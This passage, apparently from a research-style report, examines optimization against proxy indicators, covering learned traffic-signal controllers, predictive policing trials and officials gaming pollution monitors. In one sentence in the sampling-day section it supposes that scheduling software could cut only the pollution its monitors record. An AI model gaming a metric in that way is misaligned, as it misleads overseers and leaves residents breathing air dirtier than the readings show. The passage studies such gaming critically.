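| Pedestrian, current demand | 5.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Pedestrian, double demand | 6.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Vehicle, current demand | 31.3 | 20.7 | 20.8 |
| Vehicle, double demand | 42.6 | 25.9 | 20.5 |

At current demand, the learned controller saves almost no one any time compared with the existing arrangement. At double demand, vehicles wait about 21 percent less and pedestrians slightly less. The signals also separate vehicles from pedestrians. Without them, the simulation produced more conflicts over who goes first as traffic grew, up to an average of 28 at two and a half times current demand. Fixed timing is also easy to improve on for this road, because it holds each green at the intersection for 90 seconds although a vehicle arrives only about every 18 seconds. Both groups can gain at once because so much green time is wasted, and a comparison with signals that already respond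 to traffic would probably show smaller gains. *DeCoR* (2026) extends the approach by letting software choose the crosswalk layout as well as the signal timing.

### Adding safety to the goal

Counting pedestrians' waiting time does not protect their safety. *Multi-Objective Multi-Step Adaptive Traffic Control (MOMSATC)* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a Melbourne intersection under three controllers. The first was the standard Australian type, which responds to detectors and push buttons. The second used reinforcement learning to reduce delay alone. The third, the paper's own, put safety first.

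The model estimates safety from near misses. If two road users would collide in one second on their current paths, it puts the chance of a crash at 14 percent, which falls to 2 percent if they would collide in two seconds. In a crash, a 46-year-old pedestrian's chance of serious or fatal injury is 11 percent at 30 kilometers per hour and 37 percent at 50. The model then converts the risk into dollars, based on estimates of what people would pay to avoid such injuries. Before each signal cycle, the controller predicts the results of more than 260,000 possible timings. It discards those whose predicted risk to pedestrians is more than 50 percent above the lowest available, does the same for vehicles, and picks the remaining timing with the least delay.

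The delay-only controller cut total delay by 11 percent for pedestrians and 8 percent for vehicles compared with the standard controller. But safety costs rose by 21 percent for pedestrians and became eight times as high for vehicles. The safety-first controller cut safety costs by 46 percent for pedestrians and 48 percent for vehicles, but increased delays by 26 percent and 10 percent, respectively. In the simulated traffic, this added about 14 seconds per pedestrian and 3 per vehicle.

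The delay results are much more reliable than the safety results. Over 20 simulated hours, the pedestrian safety cost was $8,029 ± 6,596 under the standard controller and $4,300 ± 4,339 under the safety-first one, so the improvement could be due to chance. The eightfold increase for vehicles is even less certain, at $69,728 ± 110,236. The model that predicts risk was only slightly better than guessing. If longer waits lead more people to cross against the light, part of any safety gain would disappear.

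Improving safety doesn't always make traffic slower. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025), robot vehicles share the roads with human drivers. When 90 percent of the vehicles were robots, a reward that included fairness and safety gave a conflict rate of 2.85 percent, compared with 20.58 percent for an earlier method focused on efficiency, and average waits were similar or shorter. A better-chosen measure can also improve outcomes that it leaves out. In *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a reward for keeping vehicles moving gave the lowest emissions of the methods tested, although it had no separate term for emissions. Some rewards based on a single measure of congestion shortened travel times but increased emissions or let fewer vehicles through. These results fit the distinction between goods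 that compete with the indicator and goods that benefit from the work done to improve it.

### Outside the simulation

Sensors usually work in these simulations. The simulated Melbourne controller detects every vehicle and pedestrian within 50 meters, and *Momentum Based Reward Design* tests a single, fully observed intersection. On a real street, a camera might miss people in heavy rain, and a controller that gives green time to the people it detects would then keep the others waiting. The epidemic simulation includes imperfect testing, but it doesn't include a laboratory that stops reporting for a week.

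The simulated residents in Pan and colleagues' epidemic task also don't organize, sue the city or vote the mayor out, and the task calculates political cost with a formula. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (2025) describes losses to society and public preferences as inherently difficult to quantify, and leaves it to policymakers to adjust the reward. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025) offers a range of policies for different priorities, but its simulator is valid only for short periods and its economic costs are not calibrated to real ones.

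A simulation can reveal harm only to the things somebody thought to include in it. Charlotte's fixed signal plan gives pedestrians 16 seconds at each mid-block crosswalk, based on a walking speed of 3.5 feet per second. The learned controller can change the signal every ten seconds, and Poudel and colleagues don't describe a longer minimum for pedestrians. Someone with a walker who moves at 2 feet per second needs 16 seconds to cross the 32-foot road. The controller's reward counts how long that person waits at the curb, but not whether they finish crossing before the light changes.

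## Field trials of predictive policing

Predictive policing directs police using statistical forecasts of where crime will occur or who will be involved. The software picks the places or people and officers decide what to do about them, so it has a smaller role than the simulated traffic controllers did. The indicator is recorded crime. Researchers have run randomized trials of forecast-based patrols in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia, and have compared people on a Chicago police list with similar people who were not on it. None of these studies shows convincingly that using forecasts reduced crime, though most were too small to rule out a useful reduction.

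### How the software picks a block

The best-known product, PredPol, adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. A burglary makes another burglary nearby more likely for a while, much as an earthquake does with further tremors. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a police division into boxes 150 meters on a side, about the size of a city block. The expected number of crimes per day in a box at time t is

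λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

The background rate, μ, reflects how much crime police recorded in the box over the past 365 days. The sum adds a temporary rise for each earlier crime, at time tᵢ, in the box. On average, one crime directly sets off θ more, and ω determines how fast the added risk fades.

Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. Right after a burglary, the rate triples to 0.03. A week later, half of the increase has faded and the rate is 0.02. Even at the peak rate, about 97 days out of 100 would pass without a burglary there.

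Nobody can observe which burglaries are aftershocks, so the software estimates this from the records. It starts with a guess at μ, θ and ω and calculates the probability that each crime came from the background or from a particular earlier crime. It uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. Every morning it ranks the boxes and puts the top 20 on a map. The model doesn't account for where officers have been, so if a patrol cuts short a run of burglaries, the software treats the block as quieter. It also inherits any gaps or biases in the crime records.

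### Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues tested the model in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the software and a crime analyst separately marked boxes on a map as likely sites of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles. Officers then received one of the two maps at random. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. Officers spent their free time in the boxes and chose their own tactics. The trial days in the three divisions added up to 510.

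The software forecast crime better than the analysts did. In the Southwest division, researchers scored each map on days when officers were using the other one. The software's boxes captured 4.7 percent of crimes and the analyst's captured 2.1 percent, though each set covered about 1.3 percent of the division. In Kent, England, the researchers tested only accuracy, for 58 days, without sending patrols. The software captured 9.8 percent of crimes in one district, compared with 6.8 percent for the local analyst, and 6.8 percent in another, compared with 4.0 percent.

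The evidence that this prevented crime is much weaker. According to Mohler and colleagues, patrols based on the software's maps reduced crime by 7.4 percent, or 4.3 crimes per division per week. They estimated this by relating the number of crimes each day to the minutes officers spent in the boxes. But the trial randomized only which map officers used, not how long they stayed. Officers went to the boxes between calls, so they would have had less time to go on days with many crimes. Days with more patrol time could therefore have had less crime even if the patrols prevented none.

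Comparing the two kinds of days avoids this problem, and the paper's accuracy tables contain the numbers. The Foothill division had 346 of the targeted crimes on its 62 days with the software's maps and 347 on its 62 days with the analyst's. Southwest had 981 and 986, over 117 days each, and North Hollywood averaged 8.7 and 8.9 a day. Overall, crime was about 1 percent lower with the software's maps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Officers patrolled on both kinds of days, so the comparison can't show whether the patrols themselves prevented crime. But it gives little reason to think that the better forecasts prevented more crime.

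The calculation based on minutes doesn't clearly separate the two maps either. It gives 0.98 fewer crimes per 1,000 minutes of patrol with the software's maps (standard error 0.43) and 0.47 fewer with the analysts' (standard error 0.51). The paper projects that the software would save Los Angeles $17.3 million a year, but this projection relies on the 7.4 percent figure and assumes that the alternative is no patrol in the boxes.

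The paper discloses that two of its seven authors co-founded PredPol and three others sat on its board of advisors. Random assignment limits how much these ties could have affected the trial itself, but the authors chose to emphasize the 7.4 percent figure.

### Shreveport

The police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, built its own model and tested it from June to December 2012. The research organization RAND published the results in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). The model estimated the chance that each 400-by-400-foot square would have at least one property crime in the next month. It used past property crime, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder and the season. Maps showed squares with a chance of 40 to 60 percent in orange and those above 60 percent in red.

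The department grouped six police districts by crime level, then randomly chose three to get the forecasts. All six could pay officers overtime for special patrols against property crime. The three districts without forecasts sent these patrols to places where crimes had recently clustered. The trial therefore compared forecasts with ordinary hot-spot maps, which is the comparison a department would want when deciding whether to buy forecasting software.

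Property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district with the forecasts and 24 without them, compared with the same months of 2011. The difference is 16 crimes, with a standard error of 54, so the data are compatible with anything from about 120 fewer crimes per district to 90 more. The districts with forecasts had averaged 357 crimes in those months of 2011. RAND calculated that the trial could reliably have detected only a drop of about 30 percent or more.

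The patrols also differed more than the researchers had planned. Officers in two of the districts stopped people for minor violations and asked them about property crimes, while those in the third concentrated on truancy and drugs. The monthly meetings meant to coordinate the patrols never took place. Overtime in the three districts fell from 1,149 hours in June to 351 in December, as officers went on leave, fell ill or preferred other assignments. The comparison districts greatly increased their special patrols in November and December, partly to stop thefts of holiday presents.

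During the first four months, when the patrols were most intense, property crime in the first two districts fell 35 percent relative to the districts they were matched with. The patrols may have caused this drop, but RAND looked at many subsets of the data, and crime in the two groups of districts had diverged about as much several times in the previous five years.

Forecasting looked slightly cheaper. The districts with forecasts spent 6 to 10 percent less than the comparison districts because they used fewer officer hours, 5,233 compared with 5,999. Forecasting saved money only if those districts would otherwise have used as many hours as the others. The crime analysts found making the maps by hand too laborious to keep up for long.

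### Philadelphia

In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested what officers should do with a forecast. They randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In the first group, officers heard about the forecast areas at roll call and went there when they could. In the second, a marked car with uniformed officers patrolled those areas full time. In the third, an unmarked car did the same, with officers often in plain clothes. The fourth group had no access to the forecasts and policed as usual.

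A program called HunchLab chose three 500-by-500-foot squares in each district for each eight-hour shift. It based its choices on past crime, the time of day and week, and features of the area such as bus stops, vacant houses and household income. Cars could hardly stay inside a single square, so the researchers also counted crimes in the adjacent squares. They tested daytime patrols against property crime in the summer of 2015 and evening patrols against violent crime the following winter, with a new random assignment.

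Property crime was 31 percent lower in the areas with marked cars than in the comparison areas, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 73 percent lower to 78 percent higher. Ratcliffe and colleagues report a p-value of 0.208, but this seems to count only reductions in crime, and an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.44. A difference this large could easily occur by chance if the cars had no effect. Estimated property crime was 11 percent higher in the roll-call group and 13 percent higher in the unmarked-car group than in the comparison group, and chance could easily explain these differences too.

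Very little crime happens on a few blocks in eight hours, which makes a reduction hard to detect. In the five comparison districts, the forecast areas had 68 property crimes in three months, or 13.6 per district. A reduction of 31 percent would be about four crimes per district. But the comparison districts, which had no special patrols, ranged from 8 crimes to 22. With that much variation, a simple comparison would need about 25 districts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the reduction. Philadelphia has 22 districts in total, including the airport. Adjusting for known differences between districts could lower the number needed in each group, but probably not to five.

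Violent crime was rarer still, with 24 cases in the five comparison areas over three months. It was 56 percent higher in the roll-call group, which would be fewer than three additional crimes per district. This difference is not good evidence that telling officers about a forecast causes violence.

Even if the 31 percent reduction is real, it would lower property crime across a whole district by only about 4 percent during those hours, because the forecast areas contained only 14 percent of the property crime in the comparison districts. The reduction might be larger if the benefit lasts after the car leaves. In the following eight hours, the chance of a property crime in the marked-car areas was about 40 percent lower, though this result was not statistically significant either. There was no sign that burglars waited for the shift to end.

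The researchers also required HunchLab to choose three squares in every district, even the quiet ones. They had it vary its choices slightly because officers in another city had found it boring to keep returning to the same block. The software would probably forecast better without these limits.

### Chicago's list of people

Chicago's Strategic Subjects List ranked people instead of places. For each person with an arrest record, the first version counted how many people arrested with them had later become homicide victims. It also counted victims who had been arrested with someone who had been arrested with that person. After reviewing the scores, the police put 426 people on the list in March 2013 and sent the names to district commanders, with little guidance about what to do. Most commanders told officers to visit the people on the list or to make contact if they noticed them.

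Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated this version in *Predictions put into practice*. The department had refused to choose names at random, but it had left some people with high scores off the list. The researchers gave more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, arrest record and connections to homicide victims, and adjusted statistically for the remaining differences. Unlike random assignment, this method can't account for things the police knew about a person that were not in the data.

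Over the next year, the people on the list were about 20 percent less likely to be shot than the comparison group. But the standard error implies a range from 63 percent less likely to 75 percent more likely, so the study provides no evidence of protection and is consistent with a sizable effect in either direction. The list also could not have saved many lives across the city, because only 3 of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year were on it. Homicides fell by about four a month after the list began, but Saunders and colleagues found similar drops when they used any of the six previous months as the start date instead.

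People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting (95 percent interval about 1.2 to 6.7). This adjusted estimate is based on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group. Of five outcomes, only this one showed a significant difference. The police said they looked at the list for possible suspects after a shooting. This may have helped them catch people who would otherwise have escaped, or it may have directed suspicion at people on the list whether or not they were guilty. The researchers thought it unlikely that the list had provoked shootings, but they could not rule it out because the date of the shooting was missing for four of the nine arrests.

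The Chicago police replied that the list's predictions had improved since that version, BBC News reported in *Gun crime tech 'failed to save lives' in Chicago*. According to its developers, 29 percent of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. A forecast that good would give the police far more people to help, but it does not show that police visits helped any of them. The list also grew much longer. The Associated Press reported that the Chicago Sun-Times had obtained a version with nearly 400,000 entries, including everyone the police had arrested and fingerprinted since 2013.

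### Forecasts and familiar hot spots

Police have long patrolled hot spots, the few places where much of the crime occurs, and the evidence that this reduces crime is stronger than the evidence for predictive policing. In a review that Ratcliffe and colleagues cite, 80 percent of hot-spot programs reported notable reductions in crime or disorder. In an earlier Philadelphia experiment, officers patrolled hot spots on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and crime was 23 percent lower than in similar places without foot patrols. A predictive program that sends officers to the same places might therefore reduce crime even if its forecasts add nothing.

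The forecasts often pointed to the same places. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, 97 percent of the software's boxes reappeared the next day, and 62 percent were still there after a month. The analyst mostly followed recent crimes, and only 27 percent of the analyst's boxes reappeared the next day. The software's advantage may come largely from staying with blocks that have a lot of crime all year, which a count of last year's crimes could also identify. Mohler and colleagues found that the software beat crime counts from the past three and seven days. They also cite an earlier study in which a related model predicted homicides better than maps of long-term hot spots. But they don't report a comparison with a full year of crimes for this trial, so it is unclear how much the aftershocks contribute.

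In Shreveport, the forecasts changed so little that the analysts soon ran the model only once a month. RAND's researchers heard officers say, when they saw a new map, that they already knew where the hot spots were. These officers valued the forecasts less than the time to talk with residents and gather information. The maps might be more useful to officers new to a district.

Philadelphia's trial can't separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the patrol, because no district sent a marked car to ordinary hot spots. A better test would send identical patrols either to the blocks the software picks or to the blocks with the most crime over the past year. The Los Angeles trial is close to this design, but it compared the software with analysts who chose locations based on recent crimes.

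Critics of these products sometimes judge them by how often a forecast comes true, which is a less informative test. *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), from the American think tank R Street Institute, cites an analysis of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, almost none of which matched a reported crime. Even a fairly good forecast would produce a result like this. In the Southwest division, the software marked 4,680 boxes on the days when officers were using the analyst's map, and only 46 crimes occurred in them. At least 99 percent of the boxes had no recorded crime, although the software was more than twice as accurate as the analyst. A department needs to know how many more crimes its software captures than a simple map of the same size would.

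R Street Institute is more hopeful about risk terrain modeling, which forecasts crime from features such as liquor stores and vacant buildings. Evaluations in several cities found less crime after police or other agencies acted on these forecasts. The programs also included measures tailored to each place, so the evaluations have the same difficulty as the Philadelphia trial. A 2024 review that R Street Institute cites screened 161 studies of place-based forecasting and found only six that met its strongest standard of evidence.

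### Costs to residents and other police work

All four studies measured success mainly with police records, which were also the basis for the forecasts. None of them used a survey of crime victims, which would have been an independent measure.

| Study | Recorded besides crime outcomes | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues | Minutes officers spent in the boxes | Stops, tactics, residents' trust, response times elsewhere |
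| Shreveport, RAND | Officer hours, costs, field interviews, officers' opinions | Stops before the program, residents' own opinions, displacement of crime |
| Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues | Officers' activities on 101 observed shifts | Residents' trust, response times, effects on other police work, crime pushed beyond adjacent blocks |
| Chicago, Saunders and colleagues | Contacts with police, commanders' accounts, discussion at police meetings | Trust, effects on families, costs, shootings that led to no arrest |

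The Los Angeles trial counted crime across entire divisions, so its total would still include a burglary displaced by a few streets. In Shreveport, RAND considered displacement unlikely, partly because a highway bordered one district, but did not test for it.

Effort shifting is easiest to see in Philadelphia, where the department took officers and marked cars from general patrol and unmarked cars from units such as the drug squad. The program therefore had no direct financial cost. Ratcliffe and colleagues acknowledge that it may have slowed responses to calls elsewhere and affected drug investigations, but they have no data on either.

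Another possible harm is that officers who want to prevent crime on a block may stop and question more of the people they find there. Shreveport's officers filled out 786 interview cards in seven months, but the department had not collected them systematically before, so nobody knows whether the number rose. The officers also thought relations with the public had improved and said residents had begun to wave at patrol cars, but nobody asked the residents. In Chicago, people on the list were 39 percent more likely than the comparison group to have some recorded interaction with police, though officers may have been more careful to record their contacts with listed people.

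The forecasts did not clearly improve the crime numbers, so these programs would be a poor test of effort shifting even with complete data on trust and response times.

### Where predictive policing stands

Many of the best-known programs have ended. In 2019, Los Angeles shut down a program that targeted individuals. It dropped PredPol in 2020, after its inspector general found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. Chicago ended its list in 2019. The city's inspector general had criticized unreliable scores, poor training, weak control over access, and the use of arrests that never led to a conviction. In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, became the first US city to ban predictive policing.

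A program in Pasco County, Florida, had more serious consequences for residents than any the trials recorded. From 2011, the sheriff's office used an algorithm to flag people, including minors, as likely future offenders. Deputies repeatedly visited them and their families, often at night, and former deputies described orders to pressure them until they moved away or sued. In a 2024 settlement, the office admitted violating residents' constitutional rights, agreed to pay four of them $105,000, and accepted a permanent end to the program.

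By 2026, standalone forecasting products had become less common, according to R Street Institute, but companies were building forecasts into larger police systems. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot sensor ShotSpotter, bought HunchLab in 2018 and later took over the clients of PredPol, which had changed its name to Geolitica. SoundThinking's customers can now get forecasts along with other police tools, which may make it harder for outsiders to evaluate the forecasts separately.

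The US federal government also uses prediction to choose whom to stop. Border Patrol units analyze Americans' financial activity and other data, then send local police information about drivers to pull over, even though those drivers are not suspected of any specific crime. The news site 404 Media uncovered this practice, and Techdirt's *predictive policing* page described its findings in September 2026. The report includes no trial comparable to those in Los Angeles or Philadelphia.

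Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited selling or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The article exempts systems that support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

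The word "solely" narrows the ban, because a system that also relies on other evidence could fall outside it. A map of burglary risk like PredPol's also falls outside the ban, because it doesn't assess individuals. Even Chicago's first list might have fallen outside it, since its model predicted who would be killed, although the police also used the list to look for suspects.

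## Pollution near monitors and pollution out of their reach

Pollution control offers a clearer test of effort shifting than predictive policing does. Governments judge local officials by readings from monitors that stand in known places, often run on known days, and detect only certain pollutants. Pollution that these monitors can detect has fallen, and researchers can use satellites or factories' own records to find out what happened to the pollution they miss. The optimizers in this research are officials and factory managers, not AI systems.

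### Measuring from orbit

MODIS, a NASA instrument carried on satellites, estimates aerosol optical depth, which is how much sunlight particles in the air absorb or scatter. It averages about 0.12 over the United States, and a higher number means dirtier air. The satellites pass over places with and without monitors, on sampling days and other days. In the programs researchers have studied, officials were held accountable for the ground monitors' readings but not for the satellite data, so the satellite data can serve as an independent measure.

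The satellite measure is rough. It covers the whole column of air up to the satellite, not only the part people breathe, and one of the satellites passes over only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning. *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2020) cites research that found correlations of 0.14 to 0.6 between the satellite measure and ground readings of fine particles in cities around the world. These errors matter less when researchers compare the same places on different days, because a constant bias cancels out.

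### Cleaner air on sampling days

US counties that exceed the federal limits on particle pollution face stricter rules for factories and can lose federal highway money. Sampling the air every day at one site cost about $41,000 a year by a 1993 estimate, compared with $21,000 for sampling every sixth day. The Environmental Protection Agency therefore allowed many sites to sample every sixth day, and it publishes the sampling dates before each year begins.

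Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared satellite data on particle pollution for sampling days and other days around 1,193 monitoring sites that sampled every sixth day, from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6 percent lower on sampling days (standard error 0.4), about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Because a six-day cycle shifts through the seven-day week, weekends should make up the same share of sampling days as of other days. It is hard to think of anything besides the sampling that would follow the same calendar.

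Zou also looked for the gap where nobody had a reason to create one. The most convincing of these placebo tests uses 490 sites that stopped sampling. The national calendar continued, so Zou could tell which days they would have sampled. The gap was 2.1 percent while the sites operated and disappeared after they closed. Zou also found no gap around more than 800 monitors for toxic air pollutants, most of which follow the same calendar but have no legal limit to enforce. Sites that sample every day showed no gap either, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out one of 1.6 percent.

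The gap was larger when a county had more to lose from high readings. It exceeded 7 percent when the county's fine-particle average for the previous month was above 15 micrograms per cubic meter, the annual limit at the time. Zou found no gap when the average was far below the limit. This fits the prediction that stronger optimization makes the indicator diverge more from the intended outcome.

Zou's evidence about who was responsible is less direct. When local agencies expect bad air, they issue warnings and ask residents to drive less and save energy. A warning was about 10 percent more likely to begin on a sampling day. The calendar influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings can hardly explain the whole gap. Still, some local governments evidently had the calendar in mind. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many makers of wood products. These plants run at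 about 60 percent of capacity, so they can move production by a day more easily than a coal plant that runs around the clock.

After a site closed, pollution rose on the former sampling days but did not clearly change on the other five days. Factories and drivers had apparently been polluting less on sampling days without making up for it later. If pollution falls 1.6 percent on one day in six and stays the same otherwise, the recorded average falls by 1.6 percent, but the average that residents breathe falls by less than 0.3 percent, a sixth as much.

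Sampling every third day seems to remove most of the incentive. Zou found a statistically insignificant gap of 0.3 percent at such sites, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a gap even half as large as the one at six-day sites. If software that scheduled city trucks or factory shifts to minimize recorded pollution could predict the sampling dates from its data, it could create the same kind of gap without anyone intending to deceive.

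### Upstream and downstream factories

A river monitor detects only what flows down to it. China's government built its national network of river stations in the 1990s mostly for scientific purposes. In 2003 it set targets for the readings and began to consider the results when promoting local officials. These officials then had a strong reason to clean up factories just upstream of a station but little reason to clean up those just downstream.

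In *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, He, Wang and Zhang (2020) used this difference to estimate the effect of the targets. Wages, roads and soil change gradually along a river, so factory emissions should also change gradually. If emissions jump exactly at a monitoring station, the station is probably the reason. A regression discontinuity design measures this jump by fitting one line to the factories upstream and another to those downstream, then comparing the two lines at the station.

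The design assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the station. He and colleagues had good reasons to accept this. Engineers had chosen the sites based on the river's depth, speed and width, before the readings affected anyone's career. Factories upstream and downstream of the stations were similar before 2003. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if each station were 5 kilometers upstream or downstream of its real location, the jump disappeared.

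From 2000 to 2007, polluting firms just upstream of the 161 monitoring stations in the sample were at least 24 percent less productive than those just downstream, meaning they produced less from the same labor, equipment and materials. Their emissions of chemical oxygen demand (COD), a general measure of water pollution based on the oxygen needed to break down organic matter in the water, were 52 to 57 percent lower. The factories reported their own emissions, but Chinese law bars regulators from using those reports to punish a firm, so managers had less reason to lie.

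The details also suggest that officials' incentives explain the difference in productivity. It appeared only in polluting industries and only from 2003. It was also limited to factories within about 5 kilometers of a station, because pollution from farther upstream mostly dissipates before it gets there. The difference was large where the city's party secretary was young enough to be promoted, but small and statistically insignificant where the secretary was close to the customary age limit. Compared with downstream factories, upstream factories had on average one more wastewater treatment system, ran about 200 fewer hours a year, and paid higher waste fees although they discharged less.

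When He and colleagues replaced the downstream factories in their comparison with similar factories far from any station, they found no significant sign that activity had shifted from one side of the station to the other. Downstream factories apparently polluted about as much as they would have without the station. Reported industrial COD emissions fell by 27.6 percent nationwide between 2000 and 2007, so officials must have reduced pollution in many places besides the few kilometers upstream of each station.

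Concentrating on those few kilometers was probably wasteful, however. Suppose the cost of reducing a factory's emissions rises with the square of the reduction. Cutting one factory's emissions in half then costs twice as much as cutting the emissions of two equal factories by a quarter each, though the river gets the same benefit. He and colleagues estimate that China's reduction in COD cost more than 800 billion yuan in lost industrial output over the period. They don't estimate how much of this the country could have saved by treating factories on both sides alike.

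### Three kilometers around an air monitor

Between 2012 and 2014, China automated its air monitors in three waves, and it judged cities by the average of the readings. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used satellite estimates of fine particles to compare areas within 3 kilometers of a monitor with surrounding areas that had none. Pollution in both had followed similar trends before automation, but afterward it was 3.2 percent lower near the monitors.

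Local governments pursued this strategy openly. *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 121 official documents from 72 cities that ordered special measures near monitors, such as coal limits, dust control and traffic restrictions. Satellites also detected heat from industrial activity 10.1 percent less often within 3 kilometers of a monitor than in areas without one. As a result, the monitors became less representative of the city as a whole.

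The estimated effect on pollution across the whole city was a small, statistically insignificant decrease. This could mean that pollution moved from one neighborhood to another, or that the monitored area is too small a share of the city to change the average much. A circle with a radius of 3 kilometers covers 28 square kilometers, while a Chinese "city" in these data is a large district that includes countryside. In a district of 10,000 square kilometers with three monitors, the circles would cover less than 1 percent of the land. If pollution fell by 3.2 percent inside them and stayed the same everywhere else, the district average would fall by less than 0.03 percent. Many more than 1 percent of the residents may live inside the circles, so the average reduction per resident could be considerably larger than the average over land.

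### One target and six other pollutants

Officials can also neglect pollutants that have no target. China's five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 required a 10 percent cut in COD emissions and made officials' promotions depend on achieving it. All eleven provinces along the Yangtze River met their targets. In *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, Chen, Kahn and colleagues (2016) investigated what happened to other pollutants in the river, some of which are more harmful than COD.

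They measured how strict each city was by the share of words in its annual work report that were in sentences about the environment. This share averaged 1.6 percent in 2005 and 2.8 percent in 2007. They then tested whether pollutants fell more between 2006 and 2009 in cities where the share had grown more. The table gives the average concentrations and the estimated effect of a one-percentage-point increase in that share. Units are milligrams per liter, except for mercury, which is in micrograms per liter.

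| Pollutant | Average, 2006 | Average, 2009 | Effect of one point (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COD (the target) | 2.836 | 2.671 | −0.133 (0.068) |
| Biochemical oxygen demand | 1.887 | 1.861 | −0.076 (0.101) |
| Ammonia nitrogen | 0.814 | 0.616 | −0.058 (0.111) |
| Petroleum | 0.040 | 0.030 | +0.0069 (0.0036) |
| Phenol | 0.002 | 0.001 | −0.0002 (0.0002) |
| Mercury | 0.056 | 0.033 | −0.070 (0.052) |
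| Lead | 0.006 | 0.004 | −0.0015 (0.0011) |

COD fell more in the stricter cities than in the less strict ones. Petroleum levels in the stricter cities rose relative to the others, though the average across all stations fell by a quarter. Both differences between the groups are significant only at the 10 percent level. The other five pollutants showed no significant difference.

Chen and colleagues conclude that officials made little effort on the pollutants without targets. The data are consistent with that, but also with large improvements. The estimated effect on lead, for example, is a quarter of its 2006 average, compared with 5 percent for COD, and is statistically insignificant only because the error is so large. The petroleum result could be due to chance. If regulation had no effect on any of the six pollutants without targets, and the tests were independent, there would still be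 a 47 percent chance that at least one result was significant at the 10 percent level.

Reducing one pollutant can also reduce another. In a study by He and colleagues, factories just upstream of a station discharged much less ammonia nitrogen per unit of output than those just downstream, although the targets then mostly concerned COD. Nearly half of the factories did not report ammonia, so this estimate is uncertain. But it makes sense, since upstream factories also used less water and released less wastewater overall. Their air emissions of sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides were no lower than those of downstream factories.

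The evidence that the factories moved is stronger. Cities near the mouth of the Yangtze tightened their rules much more than cities upstream did, and upstream officials welcomed factories for the jobs and revenue. For each additional percentage point in the measure of strictness, a city's share of national output in paper and chemicals fell by about 0.03 percentage points, nearly a tenth of an average city's share. Its share in two cleaner industries rose by 0.04 to 0.05 points. Paper and chemicals produce 44 percent of China's industrial COD emissions. The distribution of their output along the river stayed much the same from 2003 to 2006, then shifted upstream.

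Pollution that enters a river near its source flows past more cities on the way to the sea. The share of the Yangtze's water that failed the drinking standard rose from 20 percent in the early 2000s to more than 30 percent in 2010. In the Jinsha, the uppermost section, it rose from 24.6 percent in 2005 to 51.3 percent in 2010. Yet average pollutant concentrations at the stations in the table fell over roughly the same period. The two sets of data come from different ministries, but both can be right if the dirtiest places improved a lot while many cleaner stretches got slightly worse. The researchers don't separate the effect of the moving factories from that of general economic growth, so it isn't clear how much of the decline in water quality the targets caused.

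### Monitors that reduced total pollution

Other evidence from China is more encouraging. In January 2015, 177 smaller cities began operating their first national air monitors. The published version of *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2024) concludes that the monitors led local governments to enforce pollution rules more often, target enforcement better, and reduce total pollution.

In the 2020 version, Axbard and Deng use about 55,000 records of penalties and orders against firms. After 2015, firms within 10 kilometers of a monitor became more likely to face action over air pollution than firms farther away, and the difference was 60 percent of the average rate. Governments were especially strict with the heaviest polluters. The effect of a monitor was about twice as large in dry years, when there is less rain to clean the air, which shows that governments also responded to the readings.

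The researchers estimated the effect on whole cities using the central government's rules, which set the number of monitors by a city's population and built-up area. A city just above a cutoff gets one more monitor than a very similar city just below it. Each additional monitor raised enforcement across the city by about 20 percent and lowered pollution by about 3 percent. The satellite data on pollution covered the whole district, so they would include any pollution that moved to another part of the same city. The monitors seemed to work only where mayors had a realistic chance of promotion.

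La Nauze and Tan (2024), in *A Comment on "Informed Enforcement"*, reran the published analysis and reproduced its main claims. They found minor coding anomalies that made no material difference. In the published estimate, a monitor within 10 kilometers raises the chance of enforcement by 0.33 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.46. This result held in all their checks, which included other ways of controlling for differences between firms and a correction for testing many outcomes. The checks described in their abstract concern enforcement, so they provide less support for the 3 percent reduction in pollution.

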